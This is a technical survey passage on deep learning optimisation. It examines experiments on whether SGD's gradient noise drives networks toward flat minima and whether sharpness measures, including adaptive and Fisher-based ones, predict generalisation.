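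The ceiling alone also does not determine the final sharpness. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered η during training, sharpening resumed, but the largest eigenvalue ended lower than in a run that used the smaller step size throughout. The gap between this eigenvalue and 2/η also did not scale as a simple power of the batch size.

They also replaced minibatch noise with Gaussian noise added to the full gradient, either equally strong in all directions or matched to the variance of SGD's noise in each parameter. The largest eigenvalue then rose to about 2/η, as in full-batch descent. It stayed clearly lower only when they instead randomly reweighted the training examples, which makes both the gradient and the curvature vary from step to step. A diffusion that matches only the mean and covariance of the gradient noise leaves out this variation in curvature, so it can give the wrong stability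 limit.

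## Experiments on whether gradient noise leads networks to flatter minima

Under most of the mechanisms described so far, stronger gradient noise should lead networks to flatter minima. Researchers have tested this mainly by changing the batch size or the step size. Either change alters the noise, but it can also alter the number of updates, how far training progresses and the highest curvature at which training is stable. Many small networks do reach flatter minima when the noise is stronger, but it is hard to determine why.

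### Small and large batches

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training data, until the loss stopped improving. They used Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size of each parameter, and ran each setting five times. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the solution for the highest loss. The box extended 0.001(|x| + 1) to either side of each parameter x, and the sharpness was

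100 × (highest loss − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution).

| Network | Data | Test accuracy (%), small and large batch | Sharpness, small and large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | 98.0 and 97.8 | 1.2 and 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT speech | 64.0 and 59.5 | 1.4 and 311 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.0 and 77.3 | 29 and 707 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.2 and 87.3 | 8.7 and 925 |
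| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.6 and 46.5 | 30 and 259 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.1 and 57.8 | 13 and 422 |

If the loss at the solution is close to zero, a sharpness of 205 means that the loss rises to about 2 somewhere in the box. The search for the highest loss was only approximate, so Keskar and colleagues repeated it in random 100-dimensional subspaces. The large-batch solutions were still 12 to 84 times as sharp. The loss around them rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of the dimensions.

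In another test, they saved a copy of a network after each of 100 epochs of small-batch training, then continued training each copy with large batches. The copies from the first few epochs ended at sharp solutions, while later copies ended at flatter ones with better test accuracy. Similarly, in the branching experiment of Yang and colleagues, noiseless descent from later checkpoints ended at flatter solutions.

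These large differences could have causes other than noise. On CIFAR-10, a small-batch run makes about 20 times as many updates per epoch as a large-batch run. With cross-entropy loss, further training can lower the curvature by making the network more confident. For example, doubling the weights of a linear classifier can raise its probability for the correct label from 0.99 to 0.9999. This reduces the second derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds by a factor of about 100, although the predicted labels don't change.

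### Longer training and larger steps

Two papers showed that large batches need not reduce accuracy. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, compared batches of 128 and 4,096 for most of their networks. For the larger batch, they multiplied the step size by the square root of the increase in batch size, which keeps the covariance of the random part of each update constant. They also trained for more epochs with the larger batch, so that both batch sizes got the same number of updates. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained ResNet-50 on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet for 90 epochs, with batches of 256 and 8,192. For the larger batch, they multiplied the step size by 32, the same factor as the batch size, and used a warm-up at the start of training to raise it gradually from a low value.

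The two sets of results are consistent if we measure the length of a run by ηk, the step size times the number of steps. The table gives both η/B and ηk relative to the small-batch run.

| Run | η/B | ηk | ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 1 | 1 | 92.8 | 76.4 |
| Large batch, same η | 0.03 | 0.03 | 86.1 | 58.3 |
| Large batch, η × √32 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 89.3 | 73.8 |
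| Large batch, η × 32 | 1 | 1 | – | 76.3 |
| Large batch, η × √32, as many updates as small batch | 0.18 | 5.7 | 93.1 | – |

In the first four rows, η/B and ηk change together, so the noise and the length of training could explain the results equally well. In the last row, which separates them, ResNet-44 matched the accuracy of small-batch training with less than a fifth of the η/B because it trained for longer. This run had a second source of noise, since its normalisation layers rescaled signals using averages over groups of 128 images. This change alone raised the accuracy from 89.3 to 90.5 per cent.

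Hoffer and colleagues explained the need for long training by describing SGD as a random walk over barriers. The distance of the weights from their starting point grew like the logarithm of the number of updates, as it would if barrier height grew in proportion to distance. But they also point to later work that found the same logarithmic growth in logistic regression on separable data, where there are no barriers. The growth is therefore weak evidence that SGD was moving between basins.

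Goyal and colleagues attribute the poor results of large batches on ImageNet to optimisation difficulties. Whenever a large-batch run had higher validation error than the small-batch run, it also had higher training error. With their scaling rule, accuracy stayed the same for batches from 64 to 8,192 and then declined. This limit depended on the training recipe. Akiba (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, reached 74.9 per cent accuracy with batches of about 32,000 by changing the warm-up, the schedule and the normalisation.

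Hoffer et al. and Goyal et al. showed that networks trained with large batches can generalise well. Neither group measured curvature, so their results leave open whether the solutions were flat.

### The ratio of step size to batch size

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured curvature in four-layer fully connected networks trained for 300 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Step sizes ranged from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Among networks that reached about 100 per cent training accuracy, those with a higher ratio of step size to batch size, η/B, had a Hessian with a lower largest eigenvalue and a lower Frobenius norm. They also had higher validation accuracy, which was similar for different step sizes with the same ratio. In a test on MNIST with a quarter or half of the labels replaced by random ones, the correlation between η/B and the Hessian norm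 was −0.58.

However, a run of fixed length in epochs takes a number of steps proportional to 1/B. Its length ηk is therefore proportional to η/B, exactly like the strength of the noise. For small steps, the possible causes of flatness depend on η and B roughly as follows:

| Possible cause | With a fixed number of epochs | With a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing barriers | η/B | η/B |
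| Drift under persistent noise | (η/B)² | η²/B |
| Instability of full-batch descent | η | η |
| Instability from uneven curvature across examples | η/B | η/B |
| Longer training | η/B | η |

With a fixed number of epochs, the instability of full-batch descent is the only explanation that does not depend on the ratio η/B. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this case by multiplying the step size η and batch size B by the same factor for a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10. They plotted the loss along a line between the two solutions, which looked equally wide. If the stability limit 2/η determined the sharpness, the run with larger steps should have ended at a flatter solution. The solutions no longer matched when the factor was too large, and this happened at a smaller factor when the training set was smaller.

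Their comparison of schedules, also with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, reduces the problem of confidence, because most of the networks had nearly the same training loss:

| Schedule | Largest eigenvalue | Training loss | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant η and B | 19.5 | 0.056 | 88.2 |
| η alternating between two values | 11.0 | 0.054 | 90.2 |
| B alternating between two values | 9.0 | 0.057 | 90.2 |
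| η rising and falling gradually | 9.8 | 0.067 | 89.9 |

Alternating the batch size halved the largest eigenvalue at similar loss. This is better evidence for an effect of noise than the grid of step sizes and batch sizes. But Jastrzębski and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each schedule, so the stability limits may have differed. They also measured sharpness at the point of best validation accuracy instead of at the end of training.

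### Replacing minibatch noise with other noise

A more direct test keeps the full gradient and adds artificial noise. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared SGD with several methods of this kind. One added isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, scaled to the same expected squared length as SGD's noise. Another added isotropic noise at whatever strength worked best. Others kept the variance of SGD's noise in each parameter but removed the correlations between parameters, or confined the noise to the leading directions of the noise covariance or of the Hessian.

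One experiment trained a VGG-11 network without normalisation layers on CIFAR-10, and another trained a different network on 25,000 street-view images of digits. In both, isotropic noise did not match SGD's test accuracy, even at the strength that worked best.

To explain this, Zhu and colleagues calculated how fast the loss rises when SGD starts at a minimum. Over a short time t = ηk, the diffusion approximation gives an average rise of

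(ηt/2) tr(HC).

Suppose a network has a million parameters, but its loss has appreciable curvature in only 100 directions, equal in each. Noise confined to these directions then raises the loss 10,000 times as fast as isotropic noise of the same total variance, which mostly moves the parameters in flat directions. Isotropic noise strong enough to raise the loss as fast would also cause huge movements in the flat directions.

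Zhu and colleagues call this initial rise the "escaping efficiency", but a fast rise does not imply an escape. At a quadratic minimum with positive curvature in every direction, both kinds of noise eventually produce the same average excess loss, (η/4) tr C. With aligned noise, the loss reaches this level sooner, but the iterates may still stay in the basin.

The experiment shows that the direction of the noise matters for accuracy. This fits Li, Malladi and Arora's finding that Gaussian noise with the full covariance preserves accuracy. Andreyev and Beneventano found that Gaussian noise did not keep the largest eigenvalue down, but their noise ignored correlations between parameters, and they measured curvature instead of accuracy.

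### Smaller fluctuations in flatter directions

In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), Feng and Tu studied how a network's weights move around a single solution. They recorded the weights of a trained network as SGD continued, and used principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions ordered by how much the weights varied along them. They then measured how flat the loss was in each direction.

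*Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) defines the flatness F along a given direction as the distance between the two points on either side of the minimum where the loss is e ≈ 2.7 times its minimum value. The variance of the weights was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, so the weights moved least in the flattest directions. Feng and Tu found an inverse relation between variance and flatness for different step sizes and batch sizes.

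Uniform noise would give the opposite result, and noise with C = cH would give an equal spread in all directions. For a parabola with curvature h, F is proportional to 1/√h, so the measured relation means that the variance grows like h². The noise variance C must then grow like h³, because the small-step formula for the variance is ηC/(2h).

Part of the relation may arise because the recording is too short. If C = h and η = 0.1, the long-run variance is 0.05 in every direction. In a direction with h = 0.001, the weights need about 10,000 steps to spread that far. Over 1,000 steps, their variance around the average for those steps is only about 0.0017, a thirtieth of the variance in a direction with h = 1. This effect is too weak to explain the whole relation, since F⁻⁴ would imply a factor of a million rather than 30. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an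 inverse relation for linear networks.

The measurements are strong evidence that the temperature is not the same in all directions. But they only compare directions at one solution, so they cannot show whether SGD tends to reach one solution rather than another.

### Networks that generalise without gradient noise

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping and colleagues removed minibatch noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. With an adjusted schedule, gradient clipping (a cap on the length of the gradient) and an explicit penalty, the network reached more than 95 per cent test accuracy, matching a well-tuned SGD baseline.

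So this network did not need random minibatches to generalise well. But the penalty was on the squared length of gradients computed on parts of the data, and in the modified loss of Smith and colleagues, SGD's noise effectively penalises the same quantity. Geiping and colleagues may therefore have replaced the noise's average effect with an explicit term, which would support the view that this effect is useful.

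Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks without using gradients. One of their methods drew parameter settings at random until it found one that classified every training example correctly. On very small training sets, the resulting networks had test accuracy comparable to networks trained with SGD. In these cases the tendency to generalise must come from the architecture and the data, since most settings that fit the training examples also do reasonably well on new ones.

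This method becomes infeasible with more data. If there are two classes and a random network labels each image correctly with probability one half, independently of the others, it fits 10 images about once in 1,000 tries, but 100 images only about once in 10³⁰. The experiment therefore cannot show whether random solutions would do as well as SGD on a full data set.

Neither experiment rules out an effect of noise on curvature. SGD could move a network to a flatter minimum even if a sharper one would generalise equally well. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps also finds flatter minima, so noise is not required.

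### Language models

Language models are trained differently from these image classifiers. Training usually goes through most of the data only about once, the optimiser is adaptive, and the step size changes during training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured flatness in small language models of the LLaMA-2 design, trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step.

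At the start of training, sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, jumped after the first update and then fell quickly, whereas in image classifiers it commonly rises as training progresses. The same fall appeared in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, with two other optimisers and in models with up to 530 million parameters. The main runs used very large batches of 7.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so strong minibatch noise probably did not cause the fall.

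Zhou and colleagues argue that this fall in sharpness explains why training needs a warm-up, because a large step size is unstable while the loss is still sharp. With a warm-up of only 16 steps, the loss spiked or stopped falling for a while. But the plots support this explanation only indirectly, because they show eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, while the stability condition applies to the curvature after Adam rescales the parameters.

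One experiment on the later part of training used a model with 170 million parameters, trained for 20,480 steps at a constant step size after warm-up, with batches from 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. When the final weights were moved along a random direction, plots of the loss showed wider basins for smaller batches. Larger batches gave lower validation loss. For small movements in a random direction, the rise in loss mostly reflects the trace of the Hessian.

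Training every model for the same number of steps is an advantage, since the grids of image classifiers confounded noise with the length of training. But the flatter model, trained with the smallest batch, saw only about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 160 billion for the largest batch, and reached a higher loss. Its weights may also have been larger. In networks with normalisation layers, a group of weights can often be doubled without changing any prediction, which divides the curvature in those weights by four. A plot that moves the weights over a fixed range would then show a wider basin around the same function.

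Zhou and colleagues explain the result by applying Laplace's method to the Gibbs distribution, in which stronger noise gives flatness more weight relative to depth. Their derivation includes a fixed matrix M that rescales the gradient, and it requires the noise covariance to be proportional to M⁻¹. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by the root mean square of its recent values. If noise dominates these values, each parameter's noise variance is proportional to the inverse square of its entry in M, rather than to the inverse as the derivation requires.

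One of their experiments does test how Adam's noise depends on η and B. After 10 billion tokens, they changed η, B or both:

| Change | η/B falls by a factor of | η/√B falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| η divided by 4 | 4 | 4 |
| η divided by 16 | 16 | 16 |
| B multiplied by 16 | 16 | 4 |
| η divided by 4 and B multiplied by 4 | 16 | 8 |

The last three changes gave nearly the same validation loss curve, and the first gave a noticeably different one. So η/B was the better predictor. If noise dominated Adam's rescaling, the relevant ratio would be η/√B, because a larger batch would shrink the root mean square and so enlarge the steps. The curves for the first and third changes should then have matched. They may have differed because these batches were already large enough for noise to have little influence on the rescaling.

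Another result makes it less likely that early noise determined the final basin. Models that started with a batch of 0.49 million tokens and later switched to a given larger batch ended on the same loss curve, no matter when they switched. This fits the idea that small batches mainly add jitter around a path that all the runs share. The result is not conclusive, since basins with equal loss can differ in flatness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot fully explain it.

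Several assumptions of the constant step size theory fail in this kind of training:

- **Stationary distribution.** The loss is still falling when training ends, and the step size usually changes along the way, so the iterates need not reach a stationary distribution.
- **Fixed noise.** Adam's rescaling depends on recent gradients, so the weights alone no longer determine the distribution of the next step.
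- **Unbiased gradients.** Gradient clipping shortens unusually long gradients, and the average of the clipped gradients can differ from the full gradient.
- **Interpolation.** A model that sees each text about once cannot fit all of it exactly, so the noise persists.

The last difference makes the theory of slow drift more relevant here than in image classifiers that fit all their data. But the drift may not be towards flatter solutions, because Xu and colleagues expect the noise to be uneven across tokens, and this unevenness could favour sharper ones.

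### Which explanations the experiments can separate

| Observation | Explanations it leaves open | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches give flatter solutions (Keskar and colleagues) | Barrier crossing, drift, instability, longer training | Batch size having no effect on flatness |
| Large batches can match small-batch accuracy (Hoffer and colleagues; Goyal and colleagues) | All explanations of flatness | An unavoidable loss of accuracy with large batches |
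| Equal η/B gives equally wide solutions (Jastrzębski and colleagues) | Barrier crossing, drift, minibatch instability, longer training | The full-batch limit 2/η as the main cause |
| Isotropic noise does not match SGD's accuracy (Zhu and colleagues) | Barrier crossing, drift or instability with aligned noise | Uniform noise as a model of SGD |
| Weights vary least in flat directions (Feng and Tu) | Any preference between minima, or none | A single temperature for all directions |
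| Networks generalise without minibatch noise (Geiping and colleagues; Chiang and colleagues) | All effects of noise on curvature | Noise being necessary for generalisation |
| Small batches give wider basins in language models (Zhou and colleagues) | Noise, less data, larger weights | A fixed limit that depends only on η |

It is particularly hard to show that noise carries networks over barriers between minima. The escape tests of Xie and colleagues did not show that networks entered another basin, and in the 2022 valley model of Yang and colleagues, stronger noise led to flatter places with no barrier to cross. A trend in flatness with η/B is therefore equally compatible with movement along a connected valley.

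Changing the noise partway through a run is more informative, because the runs share the same history up to that point. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch descent, its rising curvature levelled off, which ties the rise to the noise. One could use the same switch to distinguish drift from instability by making it at a step size far below the stability limit and comparing curvatures at equal training loss. Searching for low-loss paths between the resulting solutions would then help show whether SGD had to cross a barrier.

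## Whether flatness predicts generalisation

Whether flat minima do better on new data is a separate question from whether SGD prefers them. Among networks that differ only in training batch size, flatter solutions often have a smaller generalisation gap (the difference between performance on training data and on new data). In broader comparisons, this link can disappear or reverse.

### Three arguments for a link

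The oldest argument is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's, based on description length. Suppose a weight lies in a range of width R and can move by s in either direction without noticeably raising the loss. Storing it then takes about log₂(R/2s) bits. Since s is proportional to 1/√h, a minimum with a quarter of the curvature saves one bit per weight. If a network takes b bits in a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new data exceeds its training error by at most

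√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.08 for 1,000 bits. For a million bits it is 2.6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) says that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thought flatness was not enough by itself and that the minimum should also be equally flat in every weight.

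Another argument, which *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) states briefly, treats the test loss as a slightly perturbed copy of the training loss. If both are parabolas of curvature h with minima a distance Δ apart, the test loss at the training minimum is ½hΔ² above its lowest value. For Δ = 0.1 this is 0.05 at h = 10 and 0.005 at h = 1. But the argument assumes that Δ is the same at flat and sharp minima, which is often false. Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known variance v, using the loss (x − y)²/(2v). The curvature is 1/v. The training minimum is the average of the n observations, and its expected squared distance from the true mean is v/n. The expected rise in test loss is therefore 1/(2n), whatever the curvature.

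PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise in its weights. Let P be a distribution over weights that does not depend on the data, and Q one that may. For losses between 0 and 1, and up to a term logarithmic in n, with probability 1 − δ

average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where the divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. Let Q be Gaussian with variance s² around the minimum, and P Gaussian with a much larger variance around the starting point. The noise raises the training loss by about ½s² tr H. If the trace is four times smaller, s can be twice as large for the same rise, which lowers the divergence by about d ln 2. The divergence also grows with the squared distance from the starting point, so a flat minimum far away can have a worse bound than a sharp one nearby.

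A valid upper bound on generalisation error does not guarantee that the error correlates with the quantity in the bound. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity. It appears in correct bounds, yet larger values typically go with better generalisation.

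### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that curvature can change without any change in the function that a network computes. The smallest example is a ReLU network with one hidden unit, a positive incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v. Its output is v·max(ux, 0). If we multiply u by α and divide v by α, the output stays the same for every input. For a single training example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is again ½(uv − 1)², with curvature u² + v² at a minimum:

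| α | u | v | Trace and largest eigenvalue of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

In a larger two-layer network, let A and B be the first and second layers' contributions to the trace. Rescaling changes the trace to A/α² + α²B, which can be made arbitrarily large by changing α. So any network that generalises well can be rescaled to be sharper than any given network that generalises badly, and it will still generalise equally well. Measuring flatness by volume fails too, because Dinh and colleagues proved that the connected low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero.

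However, rescaling cannot make a sharp minimum arbitrarily flat if both layers contribute to the sharpness, because A/α² + α²B never falls below 2√(AB). One could therefore compare networks after rescaling each to its flattest form.

SGD also depends on the parameterisation. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling multiplies the first layer's weights by α and divides its gradient by α. For α = 10, the relative change from one SGD step becomes 100 times smaller in the first layer and 100 times larger in the second. At α = 1,000 in the example, the minimum is stable only for step sizes below 0.000002, so SGD with an ordinary step size would not stay there. The objection therefore shows that raw curvature cannot by itself determine how well a function generalises, but it leaves open whether curvature and generalisation are correlated among the networks that SGD reaches.

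### Measures that ignore rescaling

Adaptive sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, the second derivatives with respect to u and v are v² and u². Multiplying each by the square of its corresponding weight and adding the results gives u²v² + v²u² = 2 for every α. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness is also unchanged by the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers. However, it still falls towards zero as a classifier that is already correct on all its training data becomes more confident, unless one normalises the classifier's outputs.

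*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure, because the many invariant quantities correlate with generalisation to different degrees. The local learning coefficient, for instance, is invariant but takes the same value at all isolated quadratic minima.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, proposed measuring curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G. This is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predictions. Their measure is

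tr(G⁻¹H).

At a minimum of the loss, a smooth change of parameters with Jacobian J turns H into J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and G into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. The product G⁻¹H therefore becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same trace.

The definition requires G to be invertible, but the rescaling symmetry prevents this. Moving along a rescaling direction changes no prediction, so g has no component in that direction and G has a zero eigenvalue. Ahmed and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by using only the diagonal of G and adding a small constant. They acknowledge that this diagonal estimate is only approximately invariant. On MNIST, the estimate was about 500 times the ordinary trace in every comparison they tabulate, so those results cannot show that it predicts generalisation better than the trace. On CIFAR-10, raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the estimate from 386,000 to 95,000, but test accuracy fell from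 80.7 to 60.9 per cent. They attribute this to unstable training.

### Does the Fisher theorem need a constant metric?

Ahmed and colleagues also state that the stationary distribution of SGD favours minima with low Fisher sharpness. Their proof treats G as constant near each minimum, which removes the terms that come from changes in G. The proof needs this assumption, but it fails even with it. With noise covariance G/B, no probability flows if

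ρ∇L + (η/(2B)) G∇ρ = 0.

Substituting their density, exp(−BL/η), gives (I − G/2)∇L = 0. This holds throughout a neighbourhood of a minimum with positive curvature only if G = 2I. If G equals H, the iterates spread equally in all directions, whatever the curvatures. The relative masses of the two minima also depend on the noise between the basins, so no assumption about G near the minima can determine them.

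Ahmed and colleagues bring the Fisher matrix G into their formula for a basin's mass only at the end. Laplace's method gives a mass proportional to 1/√(det H). They multiply and divide this by √(det G), then drop the factor 1/√(det G) to obtain √(det G/det H). Dropping it is valid for comparing two minima only if det G is the same at both, in which case the Fisher matrix has no effect on the comparison. They concede that the mass depends only on H in this approximation. Their PAC-Bayes bound also has Fisher sharpness in the denominator, so the bound gets smaller for sharper minima, contrary to their conclusion.

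### Comparing thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the largest early test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and street-view digits, stopped each at the same training loss, and evaluated over 40 generalisation measures. The networks differed in batch size, dropout, step size, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser.

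Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by the share of pairs of networks it ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly. They also computed a controlled score using pairs that differed in only one setting. A measure that recorded depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36 on all pairs, but only 0.11 on the controlled version.

Sharpness-based measures did best overall, while many measures based on weight norms correlated with generalisation in the opposite direction to the one expected. Two measures that combine sharpness with weight norms had controlled scores of 0.360 and 0.398, so they ranked roughly 70 per cent of pairs correctly. Even the controlled score does not establish causation, because a setting such as batch size can affect both sharpness and generalisation.

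Averages can also hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same study and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction in at least one training environment.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with varying weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, its rank correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, where negative means that sharper models tended to have lower error. Across their experiments, which included fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness correlated mainly with training settings such as the step size, which could help or harm generalisation. In several cases, sharper models did better on data from a different distribution. Each comparison used models with the same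 architecture, evaluated on the same training points, so differences between loss landscapes cannot explain the result.

### When the flattest solution is not the best

For some models flatness provably helps, as in the sparse recovery problem where label noise leads SGD to the correct weights. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that this depends on the architecture and the data. They identified three cases among two-layer ReLU networks:

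- In some, flatness provably implies generalisation.
- In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail.
- In the rest, such bad solutions also exist, but the algorithms still generalise.

In the last case, low sharpness cannot be the whole reason for the algorithms' success.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared networks trained with and without regularisation. They used ten random seeds, with the same initial weights and data order for every method. One method was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. These are the averages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with two rescaling-invariant measures for which higher values mean sharper:

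| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The best networks were by far the sharpest. The networks' confidence probably explains part of the difference. The unregularised networks classified almost every training image correctly, compared with about 98 per cent for augmentation with SAM, and cross-entropy becomes flatter as the training loss approaches zero. But networks trained with SAM alone also reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy, and they were still sharper and more accurate than the unregularised ones. The pattern was less consistent on TinyImageNet, where SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent and slightly lowered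 the Fisher–Rao norm.

In a simpler experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points, using 100 seeds per setting. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but both measures rose as the circles were moved closer together. Sharpness here reflected how tightly the decision boundary had to fit between the classes.

### More data and delayed generalisation

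Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, asked whether flatness explains why training on more data improves generalisation. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a minimum of the 60-image loss too. They estimated the volume around each minimum by moving the weights in each of 500 random directions until the training loss exceeded 0.1. On the 60-image loss, the minima reached by training on only those images had larger volumes than those reached by training on the full set, but their test accuracy was about 68 per cent rather than 98.

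When Fan and colleagues varied the batch size on fixed data, larger basins coincided with better accuracy, as in Keskar and colleagues' experiments. SAM also gave larger basins and better accuracy, while adding mislabelled examples gave smaller basins and worse accuracy. So flatness can help rank the solutions that different training methods find on one data set, but it can still rank a much better solution last.

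In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Fan and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97 and extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs. Training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the basins shrank steadily. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, relative flatness appeared around the time generalisation began, and penalising flat solutions delayed generalisation. They concluded that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation. The two groups measured different things, since Fan and colleagues perturbed the whole network, while relative flatness concerns the last layer.

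Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a flaw in the penalty that Han and colleagues used. It is an upper bound on relative flatness,

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²),

where W holds the last layer's weights, with one row per class, h is the layer's input and p the vector of predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of W raises all class scores equally. The probabilities and the exact relative flatness stay the same, but ‖W‖² changes.

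Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions and shifted one network in each pair to make its penalty 100 times as large. After one training step with the penalty, the predictions differed in every pair. With a corrected penalty, they matched almost to machine precision. The shift was deliberately extreme. In five ordinary ResNets, the original penalty was only 10 to 12 per cent larger than the corrected one.

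Longer CIFAR-10 runs test the causal claim more directly. The original penalty lowered test accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the penalty. But the networks did not consistently memorise the training data first and generalise later, so the penalty may have disrupted learning in general, and it remains open whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

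### Larger perturbations and a second factor

Curvature at the minimum may be the wrong scale to look at. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, combined sharpness with a measure of complexity. They looked at pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often it nevertheless had the larger gap between test and training loss. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The table compares the trace of the Hessian, adjusted for weight size, with the average rise in loss when random noise changes each weight by about half its size:

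| Networks | Trace, weight norm (%) | Large noise, weight norm (%) | Trace, output norm (%) | Large noise, output norm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 49.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 61.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 51.0 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 31.3 |

None of these networks had normalisation layers. With the weight norm as the complexity measure, large perturbations predicted the gap far better than the trace did for the first two architectures. This matters for theories of SGD because a drift that lowers the trace need not lower the loss under perturbations that large.

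With the output norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed data set, even the trace did well on CIFAR-10. The networks' confidence may explain part of this. Doubling all the outputs roughly doubles the cross-entropy on a badly misclassified image without changing the accuracy, so a network with larger outputs can have a larger loss gap even if it makes no more mistakes. For the WideResNet, none of the 16 combinations that Cheng and colleagues tried worked well.
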